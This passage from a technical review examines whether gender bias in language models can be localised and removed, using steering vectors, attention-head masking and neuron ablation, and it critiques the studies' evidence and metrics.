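Editing a single layer is a more demanding test of localisation. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, tried this on eight models with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model sentences that described people in stereotyped or counter-stereotyped terms and asked which gender each sentence indicated. For each sentence, they measured disparity as the probability of answers like "female" or "she" minus the probability of answers like "male" or "he".

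Cyberey and colleagues use these disparities instead of human labels. Sentences with a disparity above 0.05 count as female, those below −0.05 as male, and the rest as neutral. For the female and male groups separately, they subtract the neutral average from each representation and average the results, giving more weight to sentences with larger disparities. The difference between the two averages is the gender vector. They compute one vector per layer and keep the one whose projections best match the sign of the disparities.

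With v as the chosen vector at length 1, the edit is

h′ = h + λ (h · v) v

The edit multiplies the component along v by 1 + λ. At λ = −1 the component disappears, so the edit is ordinary projection removal applied to only one layer. At λ = −2 the component keeps its size but changes sign.

Removing the gender direction at one late layer had very different effects in different models. The bias score is the typical size of the disparity (its root mean square), on a scale from 0 to 1.

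| Model | Before | After, ordinary difference of averages | After, weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

In Mistral-Nemo, one direction in one layer carried almost all of the measured bias, but in OLMo-2 more than half of the bias score remained after the removal. The result also depends heavily on how well the direction is estimated. In Llama-3.1-8B, two vectors from neighbouring layers, both meant to represent gender, removed 8% and 51% of the measured bias. A failed removal could therefore mean either that the bias is spread out or that the researcher used a poor vector.

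The score has a serious weakness as a measure of stereotypes. Cyberey and colleagues replaced explicitly gendered words with neutral ones in only half of the dataset, and most of the original sentences contained such words. When a sentence contains "she", "female" is the correct answer. A score near zero means that Mistral-Nemo could no longer give that answer with any confidence, so part of the debiasing reported in the table is a loss of accurate information about gender. Cyberey and colleagues also don't report a test of general abilities.

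The direction worked less well on new text. Winogenerated is a large set of sentences in which a model fills in a missing pronoun, such as one about a surgeon who reassures a patient. In Qwen-1.8B, projections on the gender vector still correlated at 0.82 with the bias in the chosen pronouns, but most sentences fell on the female side of zero, including many where the model preferred "he". As a result, removing the direction corrected the male-leaning sentences too little. Changing λ to −1.5 didn't help.

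Subtracting the average representation of a third of the Winogenerated sentences first did help, because zero then meant neutral again. ACE addresses the same problem with its midpoint. After this correction, λ = −1.5 brought more sentences close to zero bias, and λ = −2 reversed the original pattern, so that female-leaning sentences leaned male and male-leaning sentences leaned female. This reversal is strong evidence that the model uses this component when it chooses a pronoun. The direction transferred to the new task, but the neutral point had to be re-estimated from that task's examples.

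### Adding a vector instead

Many papers call any edit along a direction "steering", although adding a vector and removing a component do different things. Addition changes every representation by the same amount:

h′ = h + c v

If h₁ comes from a résumé with a woman's name and h₂ from the same résumé with a man's name, addition leaves their difference at the edited layer as h₁ − h₂. It can move both candidates towards "yes", or make "he" more likely in every sentence, but addition can change the gap between the candidates only through later layers, which respond nonlinearly to the new position. Removal makes h₁ and h₂ equal along v at the edited layer.

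Simai and colleagues edited the final representations from Llama-2-7B to push each one towards the opposite gender. Adding a vector made the model prefer words of the new gender in 92.6% of cases, but it did not remove the original gender, which a new probe recovered with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the edit. The edit pushed texts about men in one direction and texts about women in the other, so the probe could identify the original gender from the push itself. Simai and colleagues' own method, which replaces the whole vector, changed the preference in 99.2% of cases and reduced the probe's accuracy to 63.3%. It also lowered accuracy at predicting professions by 6.7 points.

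Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, added a vector at layer 13 or 14 of Mistral 7B to reduce bias. They took 300 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes, and paired each with a less stereotyped and a more stereotyped answer. The vector is the first principal component of the differences between the two, and they tuned its strength on separate questions. It represents something like "give the less stereotyped answer on questions about gender" rather than gender itself.

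These are their results for gender, with MMLU as the check on general ability. CLEAR-Bias uses prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and its score is the percentage of answers that avoid the stereotype. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Unedited | Prompt asking for fairness | Fine-tuned | Added vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 53.0 | 56.3 | 59.5 | 67.0 |
| StereoSet, combined score | 58.2 | 54.8 | 72.6 | 62.5 |
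| CLEAR-Bias | 61.9 | 76.7 | 63.3 | 77.6 |
| MMLU | 50.7 | 34.4 | 27.3 | 46.8 |

The vector beat the alternatives on two of the three bias tests and lowered the MMLU score least (random guessing would score 25). It also improved results on two datasets that weren't used to build it. The method looks practical and promising for a model of this size.

The improvement on BBQ is weak evidence about where bias sits in the model. On half of the BBQ questions, the text doesn't contain the answer and the right choice is to say so. In Siddique and colleagues' example, the unedited model names a man with a Chinese surname as the driver who ran a red light, and the edited one answers that it can't tell. A vector that made the model more cautious in general would produce the same improvement. They report a single accuracy for both halves of the benchmark, so readers can't check whether the model also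 became too cautious on questions that do have an answer. Even if it didn't, adding a signal that outweighs a stereotype doesn't require finding where the stereotype is.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) combine the two operations in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They first move a representation to a neutral point along the gender vector, then add a chosen amount λ, from −1 for masculine to 1 for feminine. Every input starts from the same neutral point, so the change in output measures how much the decision depends on the gender component.

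They applied this to 1,000 loan applications that gave no gender. In Llama-3.1-8B, each unit of λ towards the feminine end lowered the predicted probability of bad credit by about 5.1 points. Writing "female" instead of "male" in the application lowered it by only 0.7. Strongly gendered first names produced a gap of 4.3 points, which suggests that the larger effect is real and that the explicit label was a poor test. The similarity between 5.1 and 4.3 is less informative than the sign of the effect, because the size of a unit of λ depends on how the researchers scaled the vector. Moving towards the feminine end improved predicted credit in all four models, with gender vectors from two different datasets.

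They also provide some of the best evidence that a single-layer edit can be selective. They estimated how much of the variation in the model's predictions came from credit history, length of employment and other legitimate factors. Changing the gender component altered these shares by at most 0.01, while inserting names into the application altered them by up to 0.07. However, they caution that some concepts need more than one dimension, so a single vector would miss part of them.

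### Side effects and failures

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested steering more broadly, with less encouraging results. It compared methods on two Gemma-2 models using eleven measures of side effects. Stronger steering usually caused more damage, and no method that edits activations had a better overall trade-off than prompting. The study didn't cover gender, and its result differs from that of Siddique and colleagues, whose fairness prompt lowered MMLU scores far more than their vector did. How much harm an edit does evidently depends a lot on the model, the prompt used for comparison and the definition of harm.

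An edit can also remove gender from a sentence but keep the prejudice. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) added a vector at layer 16 of Gemma-3-4B to produce replies to sexist statements. Given "Boys are careless", the model wrote that people of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility. The vector came from the last token only, and the paper suggests that bias in earlier tokens survived. Of the 47 outputs it sorted by type of failure, the paper attributed 5 to this problem and 11 to entanglement at the edited layer.

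In search models, a smaller gender gap may not mean that an edit has removed the bias. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) added a gender vector to the embeddings of models that rank documents. The gap between male and female versions of a document shrank towards zero whether the vector pointed towards men or towards women. If the vector were only cancelling a bias, one direction should have reduced the gap and the other increased it. A large addition in either direction may make the original difference negligible once the model normalises its vectors. The paper also found that late attention heads that pass on the gender signal help match query words to document words, so editing gender there could make search worse.

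Bias can also survive through features that correlate with a protected attribute. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) learned race vectors on one prediction task and applied them to another. The vectors reduced unfairness in most settings, but mainly by weakening the direct effect of race. They had less influence on effects that ran through correlated features. The edit in Karvonen and Marks's test worked well even though alumni networks were also a correlated feature. This may be because a college name leads a model to infer race, which an edit along the race direction can block, whereas a feature such as a criminal record can affect the prediction without that inference.

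## Finding and disabling the attention heads that carry bias

Editing a direction can work even if no one knows which parts of the network put gender there. Other researchers look for those parts, mostly among the attention heads, because only heads move information between words. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so researchers can test each one, and switching off a handful takes a few lines of code.

### Causal mediation analysis

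Vig and colleagues took their search method from statistics, where it separates the ways a treatment affects an outcome. Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects their illness. The drug then has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a language model, changing a word in the prompt is the treatment, the odds of the next word are the outcome, and any head or neuron can be the mediator. A researcher can run the same model on both versions of the prompt, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

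The total effect is the proportional change in y between the two prompts, where y is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". Changing "nurse" to "man" in "The nurse said that" raises y from 0.14 to 13.1, a total effect of about 92.6.

To find the indirect effect of a component z, the researcher keeps "nurse" in the prompt but gives z the value that it has when the prompt contains "man":

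indirect effect = y(nurse, z from man) / y(nurse) − 1

For the direct effect, the researcher changes the word to "man" but holds z at its "nurse" value:

direct effect = y(man, z from nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

In an invented example, copying one component's value from the "man" run raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.42, so its indirect effect is 0.42 / 0.14 − 1 = 2, a small part of the total effect of 92.6. Keeping that component at its original value during the "man" run lowers the ratio there from 13.1 to 11.2, so the direct effect is 11.2 / 0.14 − 1 = 79. The two effects add up to 81, which is less than the total. In a nonlinear network they need not add up to the total, and Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that for GPT-2's attention heads they nearly did.

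### Ten heads out of 144

Vig and colleagues tested the heads on WinoBias rather than on the nurse prompt. One WinoBias example is a sentence about a nurse who examined a farmer. The outcome is the probability of "was screaming", which implies that the pronoun refers to the farmer, divided by the probability of "was caring", which implies that it refers to the nurse. The treatment changes "she" to "he". The mediator is a head's attention weights, which determine how much information the head takes from each earlier word when processing the pronoun.

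A few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest, and an untrained copy of the model showed no such pattern. Vig and colleagues then built up a set of heads by repeatedly adding the one that increased the joint effect most. Changing ten heads was enough to match the effect of changing all 144, and the first six added came from layers 4 and 5. The heads with the largest effects were mostly the same on another set of WinoBias sentences and on Winogender. This is good evidence that most of the effect that passes through attention heads passes through a small set of them.

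But the attention heads do not carry all of the bias. In GPT-2 small, more of the effect went through the heads than around them, but disabling heads could not remove the part that went around them. Vig and colleagues suggest that this part may arise because the word "he" itself makes "was caring" less likely, whatever occupations the sentence mentions.

Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect. Ten heads can still match the total if the contributions of the rest cancel out. For example, if the ten contribute 0.15, a second group contributes 0.05 and a third contributes −0.05, the total is also 0.15.

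The effect that the ten heads match is also modest. Changing the pronoun raised the ratio by an average of 25% in GPT-2 small, and that average covers only 87 of the 160 sentences. Vig and colleagues had dropped the sentences where the ratio moved the wrong way, along with the weakest quarter of the others. Over all 160 sentences, the average was about 12%. (It was larger in larger models, at 66% in GPT-2 XL.)

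More importantly for debiasing, they replaced the attention weights from a "she" sentence with those from a "he" sentence, rather than switching any heads off. This shows that these heads respond to the pronoun and pass the difference on, but not how GPT-2 would interpret the sentence without those heads.

The effect was also concentrated in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right. In BERT-large, it looked concentrated with one method of scoring the continuations but not with another.

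*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) compared causal mediation analysis with two other search methods on GPT-2 small, one of which traces connections between components. The three methods picked out largely the same components, but the selection varied with the dataset. Fine-tuning only the selected components reduced gender bias and did less damage to the model's general abilities than fine-tuning the whole model. This makes the search useful in practice, although retraining a component is different from deleting it.

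### Where the nurse's gender starts

For profession prompts such as "The nurse said that", Vig and colleagues tested individual numbers in the profession's vector, which they call neurons. The strongest effects were in the embeddings (the starting vectors) and the first layer, whereas the WinoBias heads are in the middle layers. Changing about 4% of the numbers was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and 57% of those came from the embeddings and the first layer.

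Part of this result is unavoidable, because copying the entire starting vector of "man" over that of "nurse" is the same as typing "man" in the prompt. The embeddings must therefore be able to carry the full effect. The new finding is that copying a small share of the vector's numbers is enough. Like the total effect, this result mixes stereotype with factual gender.

The two results fit together if the vector for "nurse" already contains the link between nurses and women, and heads in later layers use it to determine whom "she" refers to. Disabling those heads would then leave the association in place for other heads to use. This is only one reading, because Vig and colleagues didn't test heads on profession prompts or neurons on WinoBias. The pattern also varies between models. In five other models, the effects dropped less sharply after the embeddings than in GPT-2, and in Transformer-XL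 they increased over the first third of the layers.

Vig and colleagues also report that neurons reinforce one another. In GPT-2 small, the effects of changing neurons one at a time added up to 4.0, but changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Much of this gap could come from measuring effects as ratios, which would weaken it as evidence against bias sitting in a part that researchers can find by testing neurons one at a time. Suppose 1,000 neurons contribute independently, each multiplying the nurse ratio by 1.00455. Changed one at a time, they each have an effect of 0.00455, which adds up to about 4.5. Changed together, they multiply the ratio by 1.00455¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 94, an effect of about 93, even though no neuron reinforces any other. Vig and colleagues write that their results are robust to the choice of measure, so this may not be the whole explanation.

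For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11% of the joint effect in every GPT-2 model. These effects were small, and small relative changes combine almost by simple addition.

### Masking the heads with the highest bias scores

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias A-head?*, did switch heads off. They multiply the output of each head by a mask m, which is normally 1, and compute how quickly the model's bias changes as m changes:

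bias score of a head = ∂|SEAT| / ∂m

SEAT is a version of the Word Embedding Association Test for models whose vectors depend on context. Here it measures whether words like "doctor" and "emotional" lie closer to male or to female words in the model's last layer. A head with a positive score increases the bias, so turning it down slightly should reduce the bias. A single pass forwards and backwards through the network gives the scores of all heads, so the method takes little compute even for large models. A derivative describes only small changes, though, so it may not predict the effect of setting m to zero.

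In BERT-base, 45 of the 144 heads had positive scores, and these heads were spread over all layers. Most scores were close to zero, but a few were much higher. Yang and colleagues masked different sets of heads and measured SEAT and pseudo-perplexity, a measure of how badly BERT predicts missing words. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Masked heads | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
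| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| 3 lowest scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| All 45 positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

The scores clearly contain information about bias. Masking the three highest-scoring heads reduced it, masking the three lowest increased it, and masking random heads didn't help. With the highest-scoring heads masked, BERT still did about as well as before on a standard set of language-understanding tasks.

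But the reduction is only 10%, and masking the other 42 heads with positive scores didn't reduce SEAT further. If the 45 heads together held the bias, masking them all should have removed most of it. The rest of the bias could sit in the embeddings or the feed-forward blocks, which Yang and colleagues didn't examine, or the remaining heads may compensate for the masked ones.

The test is also circular, because SEAT both selects the heads and grades the result. Yang and colleagues recognised this and repeated the masking with a second measure, which compares the probabilities that BERT gives to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "[blank] is emotional". The results are mixed:

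| Masked heads | Career vs family | Maths vs arts | Science vs arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| Top 10 | 1.39 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Top 20 | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Top 30 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Top 40 | 1.31 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| All 45 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

Some of these drops are large, so the heads affect BERT's predictions as well as its vectors. But the best number of heads to mask is different for each test, so a developer would have to choose which stereotype to reduce. Masking all 45 increased the career bias, while masking the top 20 improved two of the tests and left the third unchanged. This check also didn't mask random heads for comparison.

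### Removing part of a head's output

A head can do several jobs, so zeroing its whole output may remove much more than bias. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) proposes ROBIN, a method that selects heads and then removes only a few directions from each.

ROBIN starts with 1,584 pairs of WinoBias sentences that differ only in their pronouns. For each sentence, it computes a loss that is high if the model gives the pronoun a low probability. It then computes the gradient of this loss with respect to each head's attention weights, which measures how strongly the loss depends on them. It ranks heads by combining the average size of this gradient, which gives more weight to heads that matter a little in many sentences, with the average of its square, which gives more weight to heads that matter a lot in a few.

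For each of the top 20 heads, ROBIN then takes up to 400 pairs and subtracts the head's output for one pronoun from its output for the other. It finds the four directions that account for most of these differences and projects them out whenever the model runs. In the models tested, a head's output has 64 dimensions, so 60 remain.

The WinoBias gap is the average difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns, in percentage points. The last three columns show prediction error on Wikipedia text, which is comparable within a row but not between BERT and GPT models. For the comparison, Jahan ranked heads by the average gradient alone and zeroed the top 20.

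| Model | Gap, unedited | Gap, heads zeroed | Gap, ROBIN | Error, unedited | Error, heads zeroed | Error, ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |

ROBIN reduced the gap by 58% in BERT and 36% in GPT-2, and it never raised the prediction error by more than 7.2%. Zeroing the same number of heads raised GPT-2's error by 35% and more than doubled DistilGPT-2's. The methods' rankings share at least 15 of their top 20 heads, so the difference in error comes mainly from how each method changes the heads it selects. This supports ROBIN's premise that most of a head's output is unrelated to the he/she difference and worth keeping.

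It is weaker evidence that the bias sits in a small part of the network. Twenty heads are 14% of the heads in BERT or GPT-2 and 28% of those in the two distilled models, which have 72 each, though Jahan notes that eight to ten heads are enough for much of the reduction. More than 40% of the gap remained in BERT and almost two thirds in GPT-2. None of the comparisons used random heads, or random directions within the selected heads, so we don't know how much the choice of heads or directions contributed.

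Jahan also used WinoBias both to find the heads and directions and to test their removal, and acknowledges this as a threat to the result. Scores on StereoSet, an independent check, didn't improve consistently. Across its four categories, the stereotype score moved away from the ideal of 50 in BERT (54.75 to 55.75), GPT-2 (60.16 to 61.68) and DistilGPT-2 (61.87 to 62.63). StereoSet is noisy and mostly concerns other kinds of stereotype, so these scores don't prove that ROBIN failed, but they provide no evidence that the repair extends beyond the pronoun pairs.

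The gap is a difference between probabilities, not a ratio, so damage to a model can shrink it without changing the model's relative preference. If a model gives "he" a probability of 40% and "she" 24%, the gap is 16 points. Damage that halves both probabilities reduces the gap to 8 points, but the ratio between them stays the same. This may partly explain why zeroing whole heads produced the smallest gaps in the two distilled models, where it also did the most damage. It is less likely to explain ROBIN's results, given how little the error rose, but reporting the ratio would have settled the matter. An absolute difference also doesn't show whether the model followed the stereotype, because a model that preferred "he" after every occupation would have a large gap too.

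### Heads that a probe needs and the model doesn't

Other attempts to disable selected heads had almost no effect on stereotyped output. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* trained a probe on the outputs of all attention heads to tell stereotyped from anti-stereotyped StereoSet sentences. The probe reached about 73% accuracy with GPT-2 small and 80% with Llama 3.2 1B. The study then estimated how much each head contributed to the probe's accuracy and, for the top heads, how much each number in their output contributed.

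Removing about 5% of the numbers reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. But zeroing the most important ones inside the running model lowered GPT-2's stereotype score only from 55.97 to 55.85 and Llama's only from 58.22 to 57.68. These scores cover race, religion and profession as well as gender. The models' preference for stereotyped sentences hardly depended on the small, easily found set of numbers that the probe relied on. The study's explanation is that many components support the same direction in the residual stream, so removing a few hundred numbers removes only a fraction of it. The study also found that a probe could do equally well on GPT-2's embeddings, before any attention head had run.

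In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) tested a recent method that uses a model's written answers to select which attention heads to disable. The model plays a character and answers questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if the model picks a group and as fair if it declines to. The method then disables the heads that are more active in unfair answers. Alam applied it to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with questions about several kinds of social group, and disabled ten heads at a time.

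Disabling the heads that the method selected did not make the models fairer. Qwen's rate of unfair answers rose from 76% to 78% with one version of the selection and to 87% with another. In Llama, one version lowered the rate from 71% to 58%, but 31% of the answers became impossible to classify, so Alam excluded the result as damage. Counting those answers as not unfair would have made the method look even more successful. For comparison, leaving out the instruction to play a character reduced Qwen's rate of unfair answers by 79 percentage points on a similar set of questions.

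Disabling random heads from the same layers gave rates from 64% to 100% in Qwen and from 60% to 89% in Llama. A study that compares its chosen heads with a single random set could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on the set. Yang and colleagues' comparison with random heads, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing how much results vary between random sets in BERT.

Alam used only 60 questions to find the heads, compared with 2,516 in the original study, and compressed both models to save memory. His audit therefore can't rule out that the method works at full scale. But disabling heads that he selected for the opposite kind of answer did have a clear and repeatable effect, so the experiment was able to detect one.

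### Heads that respond to "she"

Alam also makes a more basic objection to methods that compare pairs of sentences. If two sentences differ only in a gendered word, a head that responds to the stereotype and a head that merely responds to the gendered word will both react to the change, so researchers can't distinguish the two heads using the pairs alone.

ROBIN is particularly open to this objection. It ranks heads by how much they matter for predicting the pronoun, not for the gap between the two pronouns, so a head that helps the model predict "he" and "she" equally well could rank highly. The four directions come from a head's output at positions that contain "he" or "she", so they capture factual gender. Projecting them out may reduce the gap by making the two pronouns harder for the model to distinguish.

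Yang and colleagues allow that there may be "gender" heads that help work out whom a pronoun refers to. To exclude them, they took sentences like "women are emotional", swapped the gendered word, and measured the attention from "emotional" to that word. In one example, a biased head's attention fell from 0.0167 for "women" to 0.0073 for "men". Over 500 sentences, heads with positive bias scores gave significantly more attention to the gendered word in the stereotyped version, while the other heads showed no significant difference. The test is sensible, but the sentences came from a Reddit forum and could contain stereotypes about either sex. If most were about women, a head that attends more to feminine words in general would also pass.

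Attention heads that carry gender bias do exist, at least in translation models. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, studied three language models trained for translation. English "the housekeeper" has no gender, but Italian requires a masculine or feminine article. In "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because she helped clean the room", "she" indicates that the article should be feminine. When the English used "they" instead, the models chose masculine forms between 69% and 93% of the time, depending on the model and language.

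Manna and colleagues ranked heads by how much attention they paid to "he" or "she" while the model was producing the translated profession. They then zeroed the top heads one after another, using only pairs of sentences that the model had translated correctly, and counted how often the model switched to the wrong gender. These are the results for Italian:

| Model | Zeroed heads | Feminine to masculine | Masculine to feminine |
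|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| GemmaX2 | 12 of 672 | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| TowerPlus | 7 of 672 | 27.2% | 0.6% |

Results for French and Spanish were similar. Across the three languages, zeroing fewer than 3% of the heads flipped between 19% and 79% of the correct feminine articles, but fewer than 10% of the masculine ones. Removing up to 20 random heads changed very little. Few experiments on gender in language models show such a strong effect from so few heads.

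These heads, though, carry factual gender. Manna and colleagues explain the asymmetry by suggesting that the model tends to choose the masculine unless something overrides it, and that these heads override it by bringing in the "she". Without them, the model falls back on the masculine, which is right for "he" and wrong for "she". Someone who tried to reduce bias by disabling heads that react strongly to gender would therefore make these translations more biased.

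The errors also followed stereotypes in some models. In GemmaX2's Italian translations, ablation flipped 31% of the correct feminine forms for stereotypically female professions and 70% for stereotypically male ones. In TowerPlus the difference was negligible. TowerPlus had the strongest masculine default of the three models but also followed the pronoun best, so a model can have a strong bias and still have heads that correct it well.

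Manna and colleagues caution that they looked only for heads that attend directly to the pronoun. Information about gender can also take indirect routes, and the masculine signal may run through a different or more distributed mechanism. They also didn't test how zeroing the heads affects the masculine default when the text has no "he" or "she".

The heads that Vig and colleagues found may work in a similar way. One attends from a pronoun to the occupation that fits the stereotype, another attends to the words after that occupation, and another attends to the occupation that goes against the stereotype. An earlier study had identified the first as a head that links pronouns to the people they refer to, and researchers had also found a head with that function in a middle layer of BERT. A head that matches "she" with whichever noun seems more female would correctly choose the sister in a sentence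 about a sister and a farmer, but it would produce a stereotype in a sentence about a nurse and a farmer, because the vector for "nurse" already leans female. The bias would then be in the head's input, and disabling the head would also make the model worse at interpreting ordinary pronouns.

Search models provide more direct evidence that such heads also serve other functions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* used documents in male, female and neutral versions, such as an article on why nursing is a great career for men, for women or for "you". Using patching, the researchers traced the difference in ranking scores to the embeddings of the gendered words, and from there to a few heads in the last layers. In the smaller BERT models, about five heads were involved, and they were the same whichever two versions were compared. In MiniLM, a six-layer model,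 the effect was spread over more heads.

Setting these heads to their average output reduced the score differences, especially between male and female versions. But it didn't reduce the largest differences between neutral and gendered versions. Many of those came from queries like "when is a partner too tall?", which share the word "partner" with the neutral document, so that document matches better for a reason unrelated to bias. The heads also attended more to words from the query when a document was relevant. The study concludes that the heads combine several signals rather than forming a dedicated gender circuit.

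The image model that Yasser and colleagues studied shows a similar overlap. One of its four gender heads was also among the heads they identified for age, and ablating the age heads reduced gender bias by almost as much as ablating the gender heads (0.015 versus 0.019). Ablating the gender heads slightly improved overall accuracy. But of the 19 occupations with a significant gender bias, 11 improved, 7 got worse and 1 stayed the same.

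## Whether stereotypes can be removed without losing knowledge of gender

Some of the heads that pass on stereotypes also seem to help a model work out whom "she" refers to. If that is typical, removing a stereotype will usually also remove some of the model's factual knowledge of gender, and premise 4, that the part removed does little else, is false. Two recent studies tested this and disagree. Veloso and Schütze conclude that stereotype and factual gender are "severely entangled", which makes ablation unreliable for reducing bias. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, conclude that ablation can reduce gender bias without harming a model's ability to recognise gender.

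### Prompts for both kinds of gender

Veloso and Schütze's benchmark, GKnow, consists of prompts that contain a cue to someone's gender and call for a gendered word. The cue can be a pronoun, an explicit word like "woman", a first name, a noun with gender in its meaning like "sister", or a stereotyped word like "nurse". The expected answer can be any of these too. "She identifies as" should lead to "female", while "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:" tests whether the model links nurturing to women. A prompt counts as stereotyped if either the cue or the answer is a stereotyped word, and as factual otherwise. (Names count as factual, although Veloso and Schütze acknowledge that a name doesn't settle anyone's gender.)

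The full benchmark has 91,490 prompts. They used 6,992 of them, and kept about a tenth of those for testing.

### One circuit for "nurse" and "she"

They then searched for a circuit for each type of prompt. To score a connection between two components, they ran the model on a prompt and on a copy with a subject of the opposite gender. The score is how much the sending component's output differs between the two runs, multiplied by how strongly the model's answer depends on the receiving component's input. They kept just enough of the highest-scoring connections to recover 80% of the model's behaviour and ablated the rest.

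In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for predicting gender from a stereotyped word also works when the cue is a pronoun, which suggests that the model does not handle stereotypes separately from factual gender. That circuit recovered 100% of the model's behaviour on the pronoun task, while the task's own circuit recovered 91%. The pronoun circuit transferred much less well, recovering only 42% of the behaviour on stereotyped words.

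The two circuits had only 8% of their connections in common, but this figure is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, so it is low whenever one circuit is much larger than the other. If the pronoun circuit had 10,000 connections and the stereotype circuit had 120,000, including all of those 10,000, the overlap would be about 8%, and the larger circuit could still do everything the smaller one does. That would also explain why the transfer works mainly in one direction.

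But a large circuit might do well on many tasks. This comparison included only gender tasks, so it doesn't show whether the stereotype circuit would also handle, say, subject–verb agreement. A fairer comparison is between prompts that both call for a pronoun, one about a sister and one about a nurse. Here the circuits shared 46% of their connections and 66% of their components. The "nurse" circuit recovered 87% of the behaviour on "sister" prompts, and the "sister" circuit recovered 75% of the behaviour on "nurse" prompts.

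These results show that the stereotype circuit is sufficient for much of the model's factual knowledge of gender, but not that it is necessary. To test whether it is necessary, Veloso and Schütze had to remove something from the model.

### Zeroing fifty neurons

They chose neurons using integrated gradients. This method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, averages how quickly the probability of the expected answer changes along the way, and multiplies that average by the normal activation to score the neuron. They applied it to prompts that ask for the gender of someone described by a stereotyped word, then set the 10 or 50 highest-scoring neurons to zero (Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000).

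These are the results for 50 neurons. The neutral word is "they" or "person".

| Prompts | Expected answer | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped, unedited | 67.66% | 28.90% | 3.43% |
| Stereotyped, edited | 47.03% | 23.81% | 29.16% |
| Factual, unedited | 91.49% | 7.17% | 1.33% |
| Factual, edited | 79.86% | 12.38% | 7.77% |

The ablation damaged the model's handling of factual gender. The model preferred the expected answer on every factual prompt before the ablation, but on only 90% of them afterward. The ablation may still have been at least partly selective, because the expected answer lost 21 points on stereotyped prompts and only 12 on factual ones.

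That defence depends on the measure. Each row adds up to 100%, so the figures are shares among three words, not raw probabilities. On stereotyped prompts, the ratio of the expected answer to the opposite one went from 67.66 / 28.90 ≈ 2.3 to 47.03 / 23.81 ≈ 2.0. On factual prompts, it went from 12.8 to 6.5. These are ratios of averages, so they are only a rough guide. By this measure, the edit only slightly reduced the model's stereotyped preference but roughly halved its factual one. The expected answer's share fell sharply on stereotyped prompts almost entirely because the neutral word's share grew.

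For a nurse of unknown gender, "they" is a good answer. But its share can also grow just because "she" and "he" become less likely, and there is some evidence of this in the other model Veloso and Schütze tested, OLMo-7B. After they zeroed five neurons, the number of personal pronouns among the model's ten most likely continuations of stereotyped pronoun prompts fell from 308 to 130, while the number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. A base-form verb can't follow "The nurse is nice, isn't", so some of the apparent neutrality probably comes from broken grammar.

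The edit of Llama would look successful on an ordinary bias benchmark. On the stereotyped prompts alone, the model preferred the stereotyped answer 79% of the time before the edit and 53% after it, close to the usual ideal of 50%. On StereoSet, that share fell from 65% to 61%, while the share for the opposite of the stereotype rose from 20% to 23%. Neither test could detect the damage, because neither includes prompts like "The sister is nice, isn't".

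DiFair, a benchmark from 2023, includes sentences with and without a gender cue. After the edit, the gap between the most likely masculine word and the most likely feminine word fell from 6.5 to 2.2 points in sentences without a cue. In sentences with a cue, where the model should have a strong preference, it fell from 45.6 to 15.3, also a reduction of about 66%. A researcher who tested only the sentences without a cue would report that the method had removed two thirds of the bias, and would miss the equal reduction in sentences with one.

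### Are there neurons only for stereotypes?

Zeroing 50 random neurons changed nothing, so the damage didn't come from the number of neurons alone. Veloso and Schütze also zeroed 50 neurons that ranked highly only for stereotyped prompts. This changed the shares by at most 0.3 points and changed no preferred answers. Leaving out the shared neurons probably also leaves out the most influential ones, which would weaken the effect. But an effect this close to zero suggests that the neurons whose removal would reduce stereotyping are mostly ones the model also uses for factual gender.

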